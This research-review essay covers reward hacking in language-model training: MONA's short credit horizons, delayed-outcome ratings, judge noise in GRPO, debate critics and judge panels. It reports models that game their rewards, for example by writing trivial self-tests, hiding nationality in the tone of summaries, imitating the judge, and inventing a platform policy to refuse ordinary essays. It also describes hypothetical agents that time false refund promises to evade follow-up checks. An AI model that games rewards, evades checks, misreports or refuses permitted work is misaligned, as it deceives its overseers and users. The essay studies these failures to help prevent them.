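In a group with equal numbers of both kinds of ticket, the narrow ticket's advantage is +1.5 if training credits the ticket with the reply's score. Training then makes the narrow ticket more likely, even though nobody refunds the second payment. If the credit horizon ends with each step, the narrow ticket's advantage is −0.5 and training makes it less likely. The reply's high score then reinforces only the reply.

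Scoring each step separately doesn't prevent this, because step rewards usually also count towards the credit of earlier steps. Discounting later rewards would help only if the discount were steep. Training favours the narrow ticket whenever a point for the reply adds more than a quarter of a point to the ticket's credit, and language-model training normally adds the full point.

A short credit horizon prevents only this route to reward hacking. If the judge scored short tickets higher, training would favour the narrow ticket for its own score, whatever the horizon.

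### How MONA separates foresight from credit

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, shortens the credit horizon to one step and relies on an overseer to anticipate later consequences.

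After each action, the overseer (a person or another model) forecasts how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Training adds this forecast to any immediate reward and treats the sum as the action's entire credit. MONA passes back no later rewards, so the credit for step $i$ is

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's forecast, or approval. In practice, the trainer can cut each finished attempt into one-step episodes and then run the usual update.

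An overseer who reads the customer's message might give the complete ticket a forecast of 9 and the narrow one a 3, because an agent working from the narrow ticket will probably miss the double payment. This brings their credits to 17 and 10. If the overseer doesn't notice the omission and gives both tickets the same forecast, the complete ticket still earns one more point of credit. So MONA can remove the incentive for a trick that the overseer doesn't recognise.

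MONA's overseer judges a single step by where it expects that step to lead, rather than by how the work looks at the time.

The overseer should also forecast whether the customer's problem will be solved, not the judge's score. An overseer who accurately predicted the reply's score would approve of the narrow ticket, since that score is 10. Carlsmith, in a report on scheming AIs, notes that training a model on a perfect forecast of an outcome can have exactly the same effect as training it on the outcome itself.

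Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward but not later ones. The agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

### The coding and loan experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to allow multi-step reward hacking. In the two language-model settings, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same step scores, so only the credit horizon differed.

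In the coding task, the agent's program was scored mainly on ten tests that the agent had written. A judge checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. Given a sorting problem after about 500 training steps, the long-horizon agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

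Across ten training runs of each method, ordinary training achieved the higher measured reward, but agents trained with MONA did better on tests they hadn't written. Signs of the hacking appeared early, at 300 to 400 steps. Both agents were writing better programs by then, but for a problem about capitalising words, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

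Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Because this starting point was artificial, the results show what a model can learn with the long horizon, but not how often a normal coding agent would learn it.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

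MONA reached roughly that limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For two applicants with the same finances, it wrote that the Welsh one had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the English one had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

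The experiment is good evidence that credit for the final decision can corrupt the summary, but it only weakly supports the idea that the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality, taught the agent to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still used tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

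These two settings barely test the overseer's foresight. The approval in the first step only checked test correctness or mentions of nationality, so the benefit came mostly from the short credit horizon. The tasks also had only two steps.

### A longer task with a camera

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then collect points for both. Blocking the camera earns no immediate points, so the agent learns to do it only if training credits that move with the later points.

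Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, read the final results from the data that the MONA team released:

| Training | Runs that blocked the camera | Runs that did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues calculated "ideal" approval as the long-run value of each action for an agent that already behaves as intended. No real overseer would have these values, so the researchers also tested approval with random errors added. When the errors were large, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without leading the agent to block the camera, but with still longer horizons the agent blocked it again. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more planning, the agent could have a longer horizon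 before it learned to do it.

In another experiment, MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this habit in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended task. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

Heath then tried a more realistic overseer, trained from examples to predict which actions lead to intended behaviour and which to hacking. With the best version, the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of camera blocking is weak evidence that the overseer works. Heath's overseer also learned from examples of the hack,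 whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody knows what the hack looks like.

### Why the approval must not come from results

A designer could replace the overseer's guess with a simulation, where another model finishes the task from each step and the resulting score serves as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with a frozen copy of the model making the decision. The hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. The credit horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the later result.

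The same problem would affect RTPO, which values a turn by running the task to the end several times. If the final judge sees only the ticket and the reply, those runs would accurately show that the narrow ticket raises the final score. Much current research aims to assign credit to earlier steps more precisely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, refines the credit for each step after the outcome is known. Such methods help when the final score is right, but they strengthen multi-step hacking if it is wrong.

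A better forecaster can also cause problems. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and bid accordingly. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to score well.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan from its results alone if the overseer doesn't see the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have rated the move's prospects low. In Go, the final result is a perfect measure of success, so the long horizon was an advantage there.

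But MONA doesn't limit the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts equal the results an expert would get by taking over after each action, perfect training produces an agent at least as good as that expert. They still advise against using MONA for 2025 systems, because the risks were small enough that better monitoring made more sense.

Frequent approval also creates extra targets. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can exploit every added reward component, and that a single reward at the end offers fewer opportunities. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, calls outcome-only supervision a major weakness in long tasks. It describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then ignore the results. An operator who adopts MONA trades one risk for the other, which is worthwhile only if the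 overseer can judge single steps well.

Training can also reward longer plans than its formula suggests. Carlsmith distinguishes the period a developer calls an "episode" from the period over which training actually pushes the model. He recounts experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, taught agents to take the point. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes taught them to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though it was set to ignore later days.

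Selecting among trained agents can have a similar effect. If the operator trains ten support agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest monthly score, this favours any agent that happens to write narrow tickets. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be much weaker in many cases than the pressure from training updates. An agent may also acquire long-term aims that its training never required, since an agent that wants to collect points forever can earn as many in ten minutes as one that wants to collect them for only ten minutes.

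### Delayed outcomes as a check on early scores

Short-run scores also have a serious weakness, because they can reward an agent for making people expect a good result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer might ask for an 8K television when none of the three on offer is 8K. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim that some were. In one training run, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero.

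One alternative is to delay the rating. A model first simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the requirement, and the rater sees this before giving a score. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a false claim can't improve it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the advice after their decision and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on price.

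| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An operator with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work and make the opposite recommendation. They regard the false claim as a single-step hack and would rather fix it with better oversight than show the overseer outcomes, because showing outcomes can bring multi-step hacking back. The experiments don't conflict. The shopping chatbot could change what a customer believed about a television's resolution but not the resolution itself. In the loan task, the outcome was a decision made from the agent's own summary, so the agent could influence the outcome used to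 check it.

### When the agent plans for the later check

The shopping result makes longer evaluation attractive, and so does experience with short-run measures that agents have learned to manipulate. An operator who discovers a false refund promise a week after the agent made it will naturally want to use that discovery in training. But doing so also lengthens the credit horizon, and the agent may learn either to stop making false promises or to make only those that the later check misses.

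Suppose an honest refusal scores 7 and a false promise of a refund scores 9, but the promise's score drops to 0 if a follow-up after seven days exposes it. If the agent says only that the refund is on its way, the follow-up exposes 60 per cent of the false promises, so they average 3.6 and training discourages them. If some attempts add that refunds take ten working days, most of those customers are still waiting when the follow-up comes, and it exposes only 10 per cent of the promises. These average 8.1, more than the honest refusal, so training favours them.

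The operator could extend the follow-up to 30 days, which would catch the ten-day excuse. The agent might then learn to tell customers that asking again would restart their claim. Honesty earns the agent more reward than lying only if the check catches more than 22 per cent (2/9) of every kind of false promise it tries. Each extension removes the cruder tricks and leaves those that take longer to detect. Longer follow-up could therefore train the agent to plan a month ahead, even though the operator wanted only good conversations.

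This argument assumes that the agent can find tricks that keep working. To hide a false refund for months, it would have to deceive the customer, the accounts department and perhaps a bank, and one slip could expose the pattern. A business losing money this way also has a strong reason to investigate. But it may treat each case as an isolated fault and train it away, which removes the visible problem whether or not the agent has become honest. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk with an agent that sends malicious code. A scanner would catch the code at first, but if training penalised the agent for each alarm, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

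The coding and loan experiments show that models can learn two-step hacks when training passes later scores back. There is less evidence that a language model can learn to outlast a series of longer and longer checks, which neither experiment shows. Long horizons also don't always produce hacking. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude over several auctions. The agents tried colluding but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

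The most important factor is therefore who controls the later evidence. A payment record shows whether the refund arrived, so if the agent can't edit the record, waiting for it exposes a false promise however well the agent planned it. The number of customers who complain again is weaker evidence, because the agent can persuade them to wait or give up. A monthly review based on the agent's own tickets would be worse than a quick check against the customers' messages, because every narrowly written ticket would make the whole month look better.

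The operator can also use later evidence without training on it. If the operator compares 200 random conversations a month with the payment records, and one conversation in 100 contains a false promise, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. As long as the results stay out of the reward, training does not reward the agent for evading the check. If the operator chooses between agents by their audit results, some of the pressure to evade it returns.

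## How strongly a judge's score pushes the agent being trained

Training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge scores highly. A payment record can show that a refund promise was false, but it doesn't counter that push unless the reward includes it. The strength of the push depends on how much an action changes the score, how much the score varies for other reasons, and how many updates the trainer makes.

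Suppose the support agent's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points per task, and a false refund promise adds 3 points. If the reward is the score on a single task, a false promise raises it by 1.5 standard deviations. If the reward is the mean score over 20 tasks, one false promise raises it by only 0.15 points. The standard deviation of the mean is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points, so this is a rise of 0.34 standard deviations. An agent that makes a false promise in all 20 tasks raises the mean by the full 3 points, or 6.7 standard deviations.

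These ratios determine how often training reinforces the trick. A single task with the trick outscores one without it 86 per cent of the time. A 20-task mean outscores a mean without the trick 59 per cent of the time if the trick appears in one task, and almost always if it appears in all 20.

A fair comparison uses the same number of tasks, so the table compares 20 single-task updates with one update on the mean of 20 tasks. Over $m$ separate updates that involve the trick, the trick's total gain grows in proportion to $m$ but the noise grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so the ratio of gain to noise grows with $\sqrt{m}$.

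| Tasks with the trick, out of 20 | Gain relative to noise, tasks scored singly | Gain relative to noise, 20-task mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Pooling scores weakens the pressure towards an occasional trick but not towards a habitual one. Over a month of 1,500 tasks, the pressure towards a trick used in one of every 20 tasks is 13 times the noise with single scores and 2.9 times with pooled scores. Pooling equally weakens the pressure towards rare good actions, such as noticing that a customer paid twice.

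The bottom row of the table applies only if some sets of 20 tasks contain the trick throughout and others not at all. This could happen if the agent's saved notes include an instruction to promise refunds. An agent that decides separately on each task whether to use the trick will use it about equally often in every set, so it causes little difference between the pooled scores. The pooled signal is then about 4.5 times (√20) weaker than that from single scores, even if the trick is common.

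Scoring more tasks for monitoring alone adds no training pressure, because a score pushes the agent only if it enters a training update. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found that monitoring increases employees' stress, and found no evidence that it improves their performance. A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) put the correlation between monitoring and stress at only 0.11, and the correlation with performance at about zero. These findings are about how people react to being watched, and they give no reason to think that an AI agent feels stress.

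### What dividing by the group's spread does

Averaging scores over 20 tasks also shrinks the differences between attempts, which would normally make the updates smaller. The original version of GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of the updates but not the ratio of signal to noise.

Suppose the agent works through the same 20 simulated requests eight times, and each attempt's reward is its mean score. If each score has the earlier run-to-run variance of 0.6, the judge's noise in each mean has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the attempts' true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, noise makes up 92 per cent of the variance in the rewards. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so the advantages are still as large as they would be for a group with real differences in quality. If the trainer only subtracted the mean,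 as Tkachenko and colleagues did, the update would be about a sixth as large as for the earlier group of refund attempts, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.12.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in such updates. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a given task, so a quarter of the variance makes the limit four times as high. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5.

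Averaged votes have the same weakness. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with a reward based on how many people had named each item. When only one list in a group contained a named item, that list earned the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One training run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the method controlled for length, so divergence is a worst case and not the usual result.

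Reducing a reward's weight may not help either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a small reward for each step to the reward for completing a task. In groups where every attempt failed, the step reward supplied nearly all the differences between attempts, so the division cancelled its weight. Advantages stayed about the same size across a tenfold range of weights, and training collapsed at every weight tested. The same could happen to an operator who gives politeness a tenth of the weight of solving the problem. Whenever all eight attempts failed, politeness would decide the whole update.

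Dividing by the spread of scores keeps the tasks with the widest spread from dominating training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Thomson Reuters, which trained a model for legal, tax and news work on many kinds of task with different scoring scales. A compromise is to divide by the spread across a whole batch, which avoids magnifying the noise in a group whose scores barely differ. In the recommendation study, averaged rewards kept improving with a batch-wide scale, although one of the models did better with the usual division within groups.

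### Testing a judge's signal before training

Chen, Parker and colleagues check whether a judge can tell attempts apart before they train on its scores. They take a fixed set of tasks with several responses to each, and call the judge several times on every response. The variance between repeated scores of the same response gives the judge's noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. They also calculate $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$, the variance among responses to the same task when each response has just one score, as in training. This contains both real differences and noise, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

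$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

If groups of refund attempts have an average variance of 1.25 and the judge's noise is 0.6, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.08, so signal and noise are roughly equal. A judge that assigned scores at random would have a ratio of about zero. In the 20-task example, the ratio is 0.08.

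A formula from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, turns this ratio into a chance of error. Consider an attempt whose true quality is one standard deviation above or below its group's mean. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, GRPO gives it an advantage with the correct sign with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{ratio}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

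where $G$ is the number of attempts and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. For groups of eight, the probability is 87 per cent at a ratio of 1.08 and 62 per cent at 0.08. In the 20-task example, calling the judge four times on every task would raise it to 73 per cent, but would take 640 calls for one group.

Chen, Parker and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They use the ratio to reject overly noisy judges but don't try to maximize it. A judge that always prefers longer answers could have an excellent ratio, so they also compare the judges' scores with the opinions of subject experts.

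Re-running the judge on identical responses can also miss some of its inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues had three judges score 60 travel plans for groups with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that changed its presentation but not its content. At a temperature of zero, Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical copies the same score, which would make its signal-to-noise ratio infinite. But its scores for rewritten versions of the same plan had a variance of up to 1.72. An operator who runs this check should therefore also reword some responses.

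Part of the problem was that the judge kept changing how much each traveller's wishes counted. Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. Changes in the weights explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in the total scores. But in plans for eight people, these changes moved a score by an average of 14 per cent of the spread between versions, and by 38 per cent or more in one case in 20.

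Fixing the weights made the scores steadier. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance caused by rewriting was 1.57 when the judge gave one overall score, 0.96 when it chose the weights and 0.72 when every traveller had equal weight. A judge that scores a month's record in one call also chooses its own weights, so its score may be unstable for the same reason. This is an inference from travel plans, but it is a reason to score tasks separately and fix the weights in advance.

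### Ties and near-ties

A group of eight attempts that all score 8.0 produces no update. If one of them scores 7.9 instead, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The advantages would be the same if that attempt had scored 0.

Ties are common when a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases in which a judge applied one criterion to a group of answers to a medical question. Every answer failed in 25 per cent of the cases and every answer passed in 36 per cent, so about 61 per cent of the cases gave no help in comparing the answers. As a model improves, there are more criteria that every answer passes. In another training run, reported in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in about three-quarters of the groups.

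More detailed scoring can break these ties. *ARBOR* (2026) trained search agents and found that judging their search strategies separated the attempts in 32 to 42 per cent of the groups where the final answers had tied. Ties fell most in groups where every answer was wrong, which would otherwise give the agent nothing to learn from.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pass-or-fail verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. With the stronger judge, the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's ratings were less accurate than its pass-or-fail verdicts. Most gains were small, such as a rise from 0.557 to 0.589 on one test.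 With the weak judge, the models trained on ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

A longer window also breaks ties. The mean of 20 pass-or-fail verdicts has 21 possible values, so eight attempts will rarely all get the same mean. But if the attempts are equally good, the differences between their means come only from chance, and dividing by the spread turns those differences into advantages as large as real differences in quality would produce. An operator who lengthens the window to avoid ties should repeat the signal-to-noise check on the pooled scores.

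### When the judge keeps making the same mistake

Random errors mostly cancel over many updates, but a mistake that always favours the same behaviour accumulates. If the judge gives long replies 0.1 points more than they deserve, the bias is only 0.05 times the noise on one task, which is too small to notice. Over 1,500 tasks, the accumulated bias is 1.9 times the accumulated noise, and over 10,000 it is 5 times. These ratios are the same for every window length if the agent writes long replies throughout some windows and short ones throughout others, because a longer window reduces both the noise per update and the number of updates.

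*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a mistake in which a judge gives credit for a vague statement that lacks what the criterion requires. A response that leaves out a required action can then score as well as one that performs it. If this happens in many groups, training can replace specific advice with general statements. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that models learn from a judge's errors when the errors follow a pattern. When several judges wrongly doubted the same kind of answer, the trained model learned to refuse to answer.

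In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when training continues against such mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

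Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. The model also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes didn't prevent any of this, because the same tricks could mislead the judge on every call.

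Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model with a different prompt, which argued that the solution was wrong. The critic earned the share of votes that the solver lost.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge and training with correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This matters more than the extra two points, because an operator without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

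Some of the stability may come from weaker pressure on the solver rather than from the critic. Training with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and only half of each batch trained the solver. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the solver learned to mislead it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge and critic. But showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking, and asking the solver to number its steps lowered peak accuracy.

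The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed unless they limited the length of its critiques. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject the solution. They suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

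A critic could help the support agent's judge by pointing out that a promised refund breaks company policy. But without access to the payment records, the critic couldn't know whether the agent had issued a refund. Maths problems are easier to check in this respect because they contain everything the critic needs.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A more capable judge might make fewer mistakes for the agent to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The judges' scores then served as rewards for training three small models with GRPO for up to 1,200 updates.

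Every judge that scored immediately led to severe reward hacking. Most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but gpt-oss-120b gave them lower and lower scores. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this decline. The hacking occurred even though Liu, Yu and colleagues averaged within each call, using the weighted mean of the judge's possible scores as the reward.

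gpt-oss-120b gave higher and higher scores to the models trained with reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. But one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as writing a 350-word essay on good habits. It claimed that the requests violated a platform policy, which it made up, and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 outputs that the researchers read followed this pattern.

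The trick also worked with a different judge, task and method of judging. The training judge had scored single responses, whereas GPT-4.1 compared this model's creative writing with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose this model's about 90 per cent of the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to recognise it.

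Testing a judge on fixed examples did little to predict these results. The three judges below agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well before training, but gpt-oss-120b gave very different scores to the models trained with them.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (perfect = 100) | Trained models' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
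| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |

The judge in the bottom row had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and may have picked up its weaknesses. Models trained against that judge could then have learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. That would explain the high scores, but it also means a high score from a related judge is weak evidence of good work.

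### Several judges under training pressure

Several judges help if an output that misleads one doesn't mislead the others. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much a panel can overrate the response it selects. If the error in the panel's average score has variance $v$ and a typical response gets the correct score on average, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by an average of at most

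$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where $K$ is the number of responses to choose from. This assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose each judge has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and all judges share another error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With eight responses to choose from, the limit is 1.82 points for one judge, 1.09 for five and 0.82 for an unlimited number. With 1,000 responses, the limit for unlimited judges rises to 1.49 points. Adding judges reduces only the individual error, so a wider search can still find more responses that benefit from the shared error.

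In Afrin and Shihab's test on maths problems, the best single reward model overrated the answers it chose more than the mean of all five did. These results come from selecting among a fixed set of answers. Training is harder to control, because the model being trained changes in response to the judges and can move towards answers on which they make larger errors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested training with a panel of judges on school maths problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the panel's reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

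Liu, Harrington and colleagues leave out responses on which two judges strongly disagree. This removes the pressure to score well with one unusual judge, but it can't filter out a trick that works on both, because the judges then agree.

The operator could instead keep one judge out of training and use it only for checks. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) shows how this can help. One judge rated a new kind of conversational agent's responses as better, but a judge from another model family reversed that result for all seven models tested. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated at only 0.07. When the researchers hid the agents' private reasoning from the original judge, most of the apparent advantage disappeared for six of the seven models.

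Disagreement between the training judge and the separate judge is a clear reason to investigate, but agreement is less informative. For example, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high marks to the model that refused to write essays, and the researchers found the trick only by reading its outputs.
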